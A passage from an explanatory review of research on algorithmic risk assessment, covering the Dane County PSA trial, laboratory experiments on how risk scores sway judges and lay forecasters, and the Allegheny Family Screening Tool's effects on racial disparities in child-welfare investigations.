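Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore asked a simpler question, namely what a defendant would do on a signature bond. A judge can then make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who goes on to be arrested. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They add the two up, with a weight ℓ for how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative:

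cost = false negatives + ℓ × false positives

If ℓ is 1, a needless cash bail is as bad as a release that ends in an arrest, and if ℓ is 2, it is as bad as two such releases.

Nobody can count the false positives directly, but the trial shows how much the PSA changes their number. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 defendants, and an unknown number of them, N, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because a lottery assigned defendants to the halves, N should be about the same in both. If judges give signature bonds to 60 of these people without the PSA and to 57 with it, they make N − 60 false positives without it and N − 57 with it, so the PSA adds about three, whatever N is.

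Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA had no significant effect on false negatives, false positives or their total, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants taken separately. They also found no sign that judges used the score to override more wisely.

The method assumes that the PSA itself does not change the defendant's behavior, as it could if a defense lawyer who has seen the report tells the client about it. It also assumes that judges do not carry lessons from hearings with the score into hearings without it. If they did, the two groups of hearings would look more alike and the score would seem less influential than it was. The researchers used only first arrests to reduce this risk.

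### Would the PSA do better alone?

The trial had no group in which the PSA alone decided bail, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate what it would have recommended in every case. According to an earlier version of their paper, in the 943 cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and cash bail to 89 people for whom it recommended a signature bond.

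The outcomes of the 195 are on record. If we assume for simplicity that a quarter of them were arrested again, the same share as in the whole sample, then 49 were arrested and 146 were not. If the PSA had decided, it would have avoided 49 false negatives and added 146 false positives.

Nobody knows what the 89 would have done on a signature bond. Call the number who would have stayed out of trouble g. The PSA would have spared those g people needless bail, and released 89 − g people who then got arrested. The extra cost of letting the PSA decide is therefore:

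extra cost = ℓ × (146 − g) + (89 − g) − 49

In the best case for the PSA, all 89 would have behaved, and the extra cost is 57ℓ − 49. This is above zero when ℓ is more than about 0.86, so above that value the judge does better whatever the unknown outcomes are. In the worst case for the PSA, none of the 89 would have behaved (g = 0), and the extra cost is 146ℓ + 40, which is above zero for any ℓ.

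The study uses the real arrest rates and data from both halves of the trial, and it allows for sampling error. It finds the judge clearly better than the PSA once a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest. The earlier version reports thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. Violent arrests are rare, so the PSA's extra cash bail prevents few of them.

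Ben-Michael and colleagues found no weight between 0.01 and 100 at which the PSA was clearly better. The simplified calculation suggests that this is partly because nobody knows what the 89 would have done. As long as all of them might have been arrested, nobody can prove that the PSA is better, even if needless bail is given no weight. The case against the PSA at higher values of ℓ is much stronger, because it holds even under the assumption most favorable to the PSA.

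The evidence that the PSA produced more false positives than the judges was clearest for non-white and male defendants. For non-white defendants, its total error rate was also significantly higher than the judges'. For white and female defendants, the results were too uncertain to show whether the PSA or the judges did better. The PSA does not use race, but if it had replaced Dane County's judges, non-white defendants would have received more needless cash bail.

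The researchers also looked for cases in which judges should see or follow the PSA. The best rule they found used the PSA only for people with fairly high scores and the violence flag, and it reduced the error rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and asked it to decide. Its decisions also included more needless cash bail than the judges' did.

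### Bail that changes nothing

Counting mistakes this way treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested if released on a signature bond. That makes sense only if cash bail would have prevented the arrest. Griffin and colleagues estimate that about 5 percent of Dane County defendants would behave differently because of the bail decision. They offer this as one of two best guesses about why the PSA had no effect. The other is that the PSA predicted poorly there, since people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates.

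Imai and colleagues build their Utah analysis around this problem. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would cut the first one's chance to 10 percent and leave the second one's at 40. Both would get the same risk score, but bail would reduce the risk only for the first. Imai and colleagues propose evaluating decisions with a "triage score", which also accounts for what would happen under the alternative decision. Under this score, cash bail for a safe defendant can count as worse than cash bail that prevents a crime, even though neither person is arrested.

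This requires an estimate of what people who received cash bail would have done without it. In Utah, the researchers obtained nearly everything the judges saw, including the arresting officer's written account, which they converted into data with a language model. They assumed that when judges made different decisions about two defendants with equivalent files, the difference was unrelated to the defendants' risk. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in a courtroom, where a judge can also react to a defendant's manner or a lawyer's argument.

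### Why the two studies disagree about the algorithm

The algorithm alone outperformed most judges in the city and did worse than the judges in Dane County. The main reason may be how the studies set the cutoff. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so their result depends only on how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county wrote them. In cases where judges did not see the score, the county's matrix recommended cash bail 36 percent of the time, while judges ordered it 25 percent of the time. A matrix that recommends cash bail that much more often will almost inevitably lead to more needless bail, even if its scores are good. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could also test a milder matrix on the same cases, because it works for any rule that researchers can apply to old records.

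The city's algorithm was built from local cases, updated several times, and predicted almost as well as a machine learning model. Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a national checklist that only weakly separated high-risk from low-risk people there. Dane County judges also had more information, because they held hearings where lawyers could add to the file, while the city's judges usually decided from the report.

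The two studies also measure slightly different decisions. The city study measures whether the person got out of jail before trial, while the Dane County study measures whether the judge required money. Some people in Dane County paid the money and went home.

The two studies also handle missing outcomes differently. The city study gives a single estimate, but that estimate depends on extrapolating a line to people whom judges seldom released. The Dane County study avoids this extrapolation but gives only a range, which leaves many comparisons undecided.

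Both studies could be right about their own courts, and both patterns could occur in the same court. Judges there might rank defendants by risk less accurately than the score does, while the county's matrix recommends cash bail for far too many people. Automating that matrix would then do more harm than leaving the decision to the judges, although an algorithm with a better cutoff would outperform them.

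## Laboratory experiments with judges and lay participants

In the Dane County trial, researchers could vary whether a judge saw the score, but not the defendant. When researchers write the case themselves, they can vary both. They can give two groups the same file and include a risk score for only one group, or give them files that differ only in the defendant's race or income. They also know everything in the file, whereas in Virginia, unrecorded details such as plea deals might explain part of the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants with the same score.

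They can also ask participants how risky they think the defendant is, which courts do not record.

### Forecasts with and without a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. The profiles gave the defendant's age, race, gender, type of offense, and past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw a risk score, and the other 250 did not.

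Green and Chen built the score from the records of 47,141 felony defendants, using the facts in the profiles except race and gender. It predicted about as well as the tools courts use. Judges had released all of these defendants, so their outcomes were known, but the experiment includes nobody whom a judge chose to detain.

Participants earned $2 plus up to 8 cents for each forecast:

bonus = 8 cents × [1 − (forecast − outcome)²]

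The outcome is 1 if the defendant failed and 0 if not. A forecast of 20 percent earns 96 percent of the bonus if the defendant did not fail and 36 percent if the defendant failed. Under this rule, people earn the most on average by giving their honest estimate.

The part of the formula in square brackets also measures accuracy. Participants averaged 0.756 without the risk score and 0.786 with it, while the score alone reached 0.807. Seeing the score improved people's forecasts, but most would have done better to copy it, since only 24 percent of those who saw it were more accurate than it was.

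### How far a score moves people

To measure how much weight participants gave the score, Green and Chen compared the two groups' forecasts for the same defendant:

influence = (average forecast with the score − average forecast without it) ÷ (score − average forecast without it)

Suppose participants without the score put a defendant's risk at 30 percent on average, the score is 50 percent, and participants who see it average 42 percent. The score's influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means participants ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

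The score's average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than people's own forecasts, it influenced them about equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, and it raised the average forecast by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. The difference between these two increases is statistically significant if each forecast counts separately, but not if each defendant counts once.

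Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30 percent of forecasts) than for white defendants (22 percent), and below it less often (29 percent compared with 37 percent).

These figures are weaker evidence of racial bias than they may seem. Green and Chen randomly assigned the score but not race. The profiles described real people, and the Black defendants had more arrests, convictions and missed court dates on average. Once the analysis controlled for such facts, race no longer predicted departures from the score. Participants tended to go above the score for people with long records, and so double-counted facts that the score already included. However, race still predicted how much a higher score raised participants' forecasts.

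In the pretrial part of a second experiment, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), 1,156 participants each made 40 forecasts. The experiment found a larger racial difference. When a plain numerical score was higher than participants' own forecasts, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants.

Some participants had to make a forecast before they saw the score, and could then revise it. Among them, the racial difference in influence fell from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of this drop may come from the measurement, because Green and Chen compared these participants' final forecasts with their first ones, which could already be racially biased. But the racial gap also shrank on a simpler measure, how far forecasts were above or below the score. With the plain score, this figure was 2.3 percentage points higher for Black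 defendants than for white defendants, and the gap fell to 0.6 points among people who forecast first.

Forecasting first also gave the most accurate results, at 0.782, compared with 0.774 for the plain score and 0.750 for no score. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) varied the same step in a study of 531 laypeople forecasting rearrest. Some saw the score immediately, and others made a forecast first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzes the data from those who forecast first and argues for combining independent human and algorithmic judgments.

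Influence also varies between experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 study in which participants changed their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice in only 7 percent of cases. That figure is not directly comparable with an influence of 0.61, because the 0.61 figure excludes cases where the score and people's own forecasts nearly agreed.

### Knowing when to trust the score

Green and Chen's participants showed little sign that they could spot a bad prediction and override it, though courts often defend risk scores on the grounds that judges can do this. In the first experiment, the more confident people were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy for the defendants they saw. They could, however, tell roughly how much the score had influenced them.

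The second experiment had six conditions, including one that explained which facts had raised or lowered the score. People could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's in any of them. When shown the plain score, they relied on it less in cases where its forecast turned out to be better.

But participants had almost nothing that could reveal an error in the score, because the profiles contained only the facts that the score already used, plus race and gender. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judges who beat the algorithm seem to have done so by using information it lacked. The experiments can't show whether a judge with a fuller file would recognize a bad score.

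Feedback on outcomes did not improve accuracy either. One group learned after each forecast whether the defendant had failed, and its accuracy was 0.751, practically the same as with no score. Each outcome is all or nothing, and after seeing the first one, people moved their forecasts toward 0 and 100 percent. They matched the score in 43 percent of first forecasts but only 26 percent of later ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, think immediate feedback probably explains why laypeople forecast well in an earlier experiment, so the effect of feedback may depend on the task.

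### Weighing risk more heavily

A risk score can change a decision by changing the official's estimate of the risk or by leading the official to give risk more weight. In an experiment with 83 law students, a risk score led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one, which either effect could explain.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tried to separate a risk score's effect on people's forecasts of risk from its effect on their decisions. They recruited 2,140 people, of whom 1,040 worked on pretrial cases and the rest on applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, a quarter of participants forecast the risk and the others made the decision, such as whether to release or detain a defendant. Some people in each role saw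 the score. Green and Chen did not ask anyone to do both tasks, because asking about risk would have drawn attention to it. They used the average forecast about each defendant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

The fitted equations for pretrial detention are:

without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60 × R

with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87 × R

R is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so a 30 percent risk is 3. On the log-odds scale, zero is an even chance and higher numbers mean detention is more likely. A defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent has about a 28 percent chance of detention without the score and 22 percent with it. At a perceived risk of 60 percent, the chance is about 70 percent without the score and 79 percent with it. The two lines cross at a perceived risk of about 42 percent. At the same perceived risk,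 people who saw the score were more lenient than those who didn't below that point and harsher above it.

The overall detention rate fell from 44.5 to 42.1 percent, and participants detained fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble. But the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates rose from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. (The rise is smaller, from 9.0 to 9.6 points, when calculated from the paper's averages per defendant.) Green and Chen estimate by simulation that the heavier weight participants gave to risk added 1.9 points to the gap. Black defendants had higher perceived risk on average, so more of them were in the range where the score made participants harsher.

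In the loan setting, the score lowered participants' average forecast of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, yet they rejected about as many applications as before. Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more cautious about any given level of risk. The participants did not seem to notice this change. In both settings, those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

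The method assumes that participants who made decisions perceived the same risk as those who made forecasts. If people who see no score disagree widely about a defendant's risk and people who see one mostly agree, decisions made with the score will follow the average forecast more closely, even if nobody gives risk more weight. In the loan setting, people who only had to approve or reject an application may have paid less attention to the score than people who had to name a percentage. Either effect could explain part of the result.

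If risk scores do make risk count for more in decisions, whether that is a fault depends on the law. Green and Chen object that such a shift changes public policy without any democratic decision. Their objection is strongest in sentencing, where judges also consider what a person deserves, and weaker under bail rules that tell judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

### A poor defendant and an affluent one

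In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a written case about a man convicted of a drug offense. Each judge sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. The man was either relatively poor (a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school) or relatively affluent (a computer technician with a degree). Half the versions included risk assessment information, which was the same for both men. The versions were otherwise identical.

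The table shows the chance that the judge sent the man to jail or prison. The figures are as reported in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes the study at length.

| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant | Poor minus affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points |

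Judges were more lenient toward the poor man when they did not have the risk information, but more lenient toward the affluent man when they did. The reversal remained after the researchers accounted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges may see poverty as a partial excuse when they think about blame but as a danger sign when they think about future crime. The risk information may have shifted judges' attention from blame to future crime.

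If judges had assumed that the poor man was riskier and had simply learned from the information that both men had the same risk, their sentences for the two men should have become more alike. Instead, with the information, a gap in the poor man's favor became a slightly larger gap against him.

The size of the reversal is uncertain. If the judges were divided evenly among the experimental groups, each percentage comes from about 85 people, and the total swing of 30.5 points has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The researchers chose a borderline case, in which the law allowed either probation or custody and the defendant's risk was moderate to high. They expect weaker effects in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

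### Probation officers, and newer kinds of AI

In a later experiment, *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) asked 309 juvenile justice officials, about four-fifths of them probation officers, to read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. They varied whether the boy was Black or white and whether his risk label was low, moderate, high or very high. The officials estimated his chance of reoffending within a year and how likely they would be to order or recommend placing him away from home.

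Higher labels led to higher estimates, and officials with higher estimates were more inclined to remove the boy from home. But the label had no simple, significant relationship with the decision, which suggests that officials interpreted the same word differently. The boy's race made no detectable difference to these relationships.

The failure to replicate Green and Chen's finding on race is hard to interpret, partly because the study used labels instead of numerical forecasts. It also excluded 221 people who failed questions checking whether they had read the case carefully. People who read about a Black boy were more likely to get his race wrong, so the exclusions may have made the two groups no longer comparable.

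In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups. One received an AI assistant and training on how to use it, another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained on the assistant itself were more likely to adopt it. The experiment involved real judges at work, but it tested a general assistant, not a score that ranks defendants.

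Other studies compare AI with judges or measure public opinion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that language models sentenced two fictional defendants more consistently than 123 retired judges did, but it did not show the judges the models' sentences. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to rate the fairness of decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm. The ratings help show whether the public would accept the use of algorithms in these decisions, but not how a judge would respond to the advice.

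### How far the results carry over to courts

Green and Chen's participants were mostly white college graduates working from home, and a mistake cost them a few cents. Judges know more about defendants and may be less willing to take advice. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of judges believed a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. The online experiments also did not reproduce the fear of blame that Albright considers central to how judges use recommendations.

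Race may also matter less on a screen than in a courtroom, where judges may see the defendant's face and know their name. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) tested different ways of presenting race to online participants and found that many of the significant differences were small. However, Green and Chen cite research showing that judges have many of the same cognitive and racial biases as lay people, so lay participants may share judges' habits.

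People given a score often do worse than the score alone, a laboratory result that does have a counterpart in court. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the score, but judges in Dane County did better than the recommendations as the county had written them.

The evidence on race is more mixed. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites research in which judges' overrides favored white defendants more often. In Broward County, and among the Virginia judges who relied most on the score, high scores also counted more heavily against Black defendants. Green and Chen also cite Kentucky as a match, but that match now looks weaker because Albright later traced most of the racial gap there to differences between judges.

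Researchers can't confirm from court records that scores make judges weigh risk more heavily, because the records don't show how risky a judge thinks a defendant is. Sentences in Virginia shifted with the score much as the law students' did, but Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges were still more lenient toward young defendants. Even if the score drew judges' attention to risk, they kept their other aims.

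The reversal between rich and poor defendants does not clearly appear in the courts described so far. In Travis County, the score seems to have helped poor defendants at least as much as others, but those were bail decisions, so this does not contradict a result about sentencing.

The experiments also raise a doubt about the Dane County trial. When Green and Chen's participants made a forecast before seeing each score, those initial forecasts became more accurate over time, apparently because participants had learned from the scores for earlier defendants. The trial's results depend on the judge not applying such lessons in hearings without the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the trial's data to examine how assigning cases differently could change the measured effect.

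In Green and Chen's experiment, recording a forecast before seeing the score reduced the racial difference and improved accuracy. None of the courts described so far requires judges to do this. A short experiment can't show whether the benefit would last. Their first experiment took participants about 20 minutes on average, while the effects of scores in Kentucky, Virginia and Travis County faded over months or years.

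## Allegheny County, Pennsylvania: screening reports of child maltreatment

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, may form a judgment before they see the score, as Green and Chen's most accurate participants did. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) describe how a call screener gathers the facts about a family, recommends whether to investigate, and then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A supervisor reads the file and the score and makes the final decision. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) say the screener makes the recommendation after seeing the score, so the order may vary in practice.

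The county has shared its records with outside researchers, including records of a software fault that showed workers wrong scores. The research has reached the seemingly conflicting conclusions that workers narrow the racial gap the algorithm would produce alone, and that the algorithm narrowed the gap workers had produced without it.

### What the tool predicts, and how it has changed

The less urgent reports that the county may dismiss mostly allege neglect. These reports made up 85 percent of those studied by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Before the tool was introduced, screeners could look up a family in the county's linked databases, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and the county could not check whether they had looked. The Allegheny County Department of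 Human Services reports that, in those years, the county investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk cases.

The tool estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal within two years. It uses records of earlier reports, court cases, jail stays and other county services, as well as birth records, but not race. Each step on its 1-to-20 scale originally stood for a twentieth of past cases. The software scores every child in the household, but the screener sees only the highest score. Reports about Black children tend to involve more children, so this rule alone may raise their families' scores.

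The Allegheny model scored 72 percent on the random-pair measure, according to a 2019 county report cited in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere. Virginia's sentencing score reached 58 percent on the same measure, but it was used to rank a narrower mix of people, which is harder.

The county has changed both the prediction and the policy attached to it:

| Date | Change |
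|---|---|
| August 2016 | Launch with two models, one predicting removal and the other predicting a new report if the county dismissed this one. Screeners see the higher score. A removal score of 18 or more makes an investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor approves dismissal. |
| November 2018 | The county drops the new-report model, stops using public benefits as an input and adds birth records. It introduces a default of dismissal for families with a score below 10 and no child under 12. |
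| July 2019 | A third version of the model comes into use. |
| October 2019 | The default of dismissal now covers scores up to 12 if every child is at least seven. |

The county dropped the new-report model because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a neighbor who calls the hotline repeatedly would make a family look riskier.

The county now defaults to investigating reports that score 18 or more and dismissing those with low scores. The default to investigate is harder to override, because a screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to dismiss a high-risk report but, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, not to investigate a low-risk one. The default to dismiss also covered only about 4 percent of reports at first. For scores between the two ranges, the screener sees the score but no recommendation.

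### A fault that showed workers the wrong scores

For the first two and a half years, the software often miscalculated the score. When a screener ran the tool, its queries to the county's databases sometimes wrongly returned zero. For a mother with four earlier reports and a past jail stay, the tool might record neither and show a 9 when the correct score was 17. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the reports and the jail stay in the same databases. The county fixed the problem in February 2019.

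De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, since deliberately showing workers wrong scores would be unethical. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones shown on the screen. Most scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. The study covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 in which workers had a choice.

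Workers used the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its launch, but chose different ones. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Workers also often departed from the tool's recommendation. When the screen labeled an investigation mandatory, they went ahead with one in 66 percent of cases. When that label was a mistake, they went ahead in 57 percent, so they were more skeptical of the false alarms.

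Workers compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

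The investigators' decisions support the workers' choices. The investigators, who did not see the score, opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in that 11-to-15 group whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Workers could have produced these results without noticing a bad prediction. The correct score, that is, the one calculated from the right inputs, summarizes records that the worker could read. A worker who read the mother's file and gave the 9 little weight would therefore have made the same decision without suspecting an error. Green and Chen's participants had no such second source. It is also easier to find a missing jail stay than to recognize that a correctly calculated score is misleading.

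*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later version with a more robust statistical analysis, reached similar conclusions. It also found that workers followed the score slightly too readily in cases where dismissal needed a supervisor's approval.

Estimates of how often officials override the mandatory label depend on how researchers count. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figure implies an override rate of 34 percent. Cheng and colleagues report 21 percent, but they counted children instead of reports and used the corrected scores. Both estimates cover largely the same period.

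### Senior and junior screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that workers coped with the fault partly because they had learned the job without a score. If so, this protection would disappear as experienced staff left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classified 11 screeners who had handled at least 300 reports before the launch and 300 after it as senior, and 16 who had started after the launch and handled at least 300 as junior. Another 49 were temporary staff.

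Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points with a junior screener and 0.8 with a senior one. Senior screeners also investigated more often at every score, by an estimated 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and 4 percentage points at a score of 20.

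Experience made no detectable difference to how well workers compensated for the fault. When the displayed score was too low, senior screeners were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate than when it was correct, and junior screeners about 15. This counts against the idea that only people trained without a score can compensate for its errors, at least while newcomers work beside senior colleagues and read the same databases.

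The difference in strictness is harder to interpret. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, and the records may not show what made a case complex. Senior screeners may also have kept an older, stricter standard. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of whether a child was maltreated, so they could not determine which group made better decisions.

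### The algorithm alone would have widened the gap

Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores to compare workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more and dismissed the rest. In their original figures, the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, compared with 62 and 53 percent under the workers' decisions.

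County staff then told the researchers that the data contained errors and sent a better set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations, and the table gives the revised figures. The figures for the second and third algorithm-only rules come from the number of children the study places at each risk level.

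| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Algorithm alone, investigating scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Algorithm alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Algorithm alone, investigating scores of 10 or more | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |

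The gap between Black and white children would have been more than twice as wide under the algorithm alone as under workers who used it. The size of this difference depends partly on the cutoff of 15, which is not county policy. The researchers chose it because the screen marks scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because the rule produced about as many investigations as workers did in the original data. In the revised data, the rule covers about 59 percent of Black and white children together, while workers investigated about 47 percent. But the much stricter and much looser rules in the table also produce wider gaps than the workers did, as did every cutoff from 10 to 20 in the original data.

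Workers narrowed the gap by departing from the rule in both directions for both races. In the original data, they dismissed 22 percent of all Black children and 18 percent of all white children although the rule would have investigated them. They investigated about 13 percent of Black children and 19 percent of white children although it would have dismissed them. In interviews, workers said they departed from the rule mainly because they weighed the allegation and discounted scores that seemed to reflect a family's contact with public agencies.

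The revised data also reversed which looked more accurate, the workers or the algorithm alone. In the original data, 51.0 percent of the algorithm's decisions were counted as correct, against 46.5 percent of the workers'. In the revised data, the workers were ahead by 50.4 to 48.4 percent, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the analysis could not show which was more accurate. The comparison also has a selective labels problem, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families whose reports workers screened out.

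After the county fixed the fault, Cheng and Chouldechova found that workers investigated reports involving Black children 5.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same score. The gap shrank to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, once the analysis accounted for the allegations, the children's ages, the supervisor and similar facts. The gap at equal scores was smaller while the fault lasted because white children were more likely to have scores that were too high. These results don't rule out bias in who gets reported or for what, because the analysis holds the allegations constant.

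### Before and after the tool

The county commissioned a 2019 impact evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, who projected earlier trends forward and compared them with what happened in the 17 months after the launch. They found that decisions to investigate became more accurate, while decisions to dismiss may have become slightly less accurate. The racial gap in investigation rates fell from 9 to 7 percentage points, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a plain-language account by a member of Cheng's team. But the racial gap in accuracy may have grown. The county also commissioned a study of how staff adopted the tool, and an ethical review whose authors judged the tool appropriate mainly because it was more accurate than the earlier approach.

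Rittenhouse and colleagues used a longer record, covering 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under a contract with the county, still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics consulting company. They disclose these ties in the article, which a policy journal published in July 2026.

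The researchers used a difference-in-differences, as Albright did in Kentucky, subtracting the change for white children from the change for Black children. For removals from home, they added a comparison group of abuse reports that the county must always investigate. The tool could not affect the decision to investigate these reports, so a change in the racial gap in removals among these cases would point to another cause.

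| Outcome | Gap before the tool, in points | Change with the tool, in points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all discretionary reports | 10.9 | −3.3 | 31% |
| Investigation, same score and similar reports | 6.4 | −3.1 | 48% |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Removal of a child within three months | 3.5 | −1.7 | 48% |

Most of the change came from high-risk families, who are referred for investigation by default. Screeners also became more alike, and those with the widest gaps before the launch moved closer to the average. The removal estimate is less certain than the others and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

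Investigators do not see the score, so it cannot change removals directly, but it can change which reports reach them. A narrower gap in removals could therefore mean that fewer Black children entered foster care, that investigators found more white children in serious danger, or both. The second explanation has some support. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a dismissal as a false negative if the child entered foster care within six months. False negatives fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of reports involving Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of those involving white children, a larger proportional fall for white children.

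The researchers also counted false positives, meaning investigations that did not end in foster care. These fell overall for both groups but rose among high-risk families, as expected when the default sends more of them to investigation. They argue that the benefits outweigh the added false positives because investigators may offer families services without removing a child. That is plausible, but the study does not measure what the investigations did for these families.

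### How both conclusions can hold

GroupLens asks how an algorithm with more unequal recommendations could lead workers to make less unequal decisions. In an invented example of how this could happen, a county receives reports about 100 Black children and 100 white children, and 40 of the Black children and 20 of the white children have high scores.

Before the tool, workers investigate 80 percent of the high-scoring Black children and 50 percent of the high-scoring white children. They investigate 30 percent of the low-scoring children in each group. After the tool launches, the default raises the rate for high-scoring white children to 80 percent, and nothing else changes.

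| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 32 + 18 = 50 | 10 + 24 = 34 | 16 |
| Workers with the tool | 32 + 18 = 50 | 16 + 24 = 40 | 10 |
| Algorithm alone | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The tool narrows the racial gap from 16 to 10 points because it makes workers treat high-scoring children more consistently. Workers keep the gap from reaching 20 points by still investigating some low-scoring families, most of whom are white.

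Cheng and colleagues compare the gap in the deployed system (second row) with the gap under the algorithm alone (third row), while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare it with the gap before the tool (first row). Both can be right about Allegheny County because they use different baselines. Fogliato and colleagues made both comparisons in one study and found that the gap in the deployed system was much smaller than under the algorithm alone, but about the same as before the tool. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges and the recommendation together produced a wider gap than either would have alone.

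### Where the studies still disagree

Researchers disagree about the first row. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of Black children fell slightly after the launch and those of white children rose slightly, and concluded that the tool neither reduced nor worsened the disparities. Revised figures from Stapleton and colleagues show a fall of 0.7 points, compared with 3.3 points in the published Rittenhouse study.

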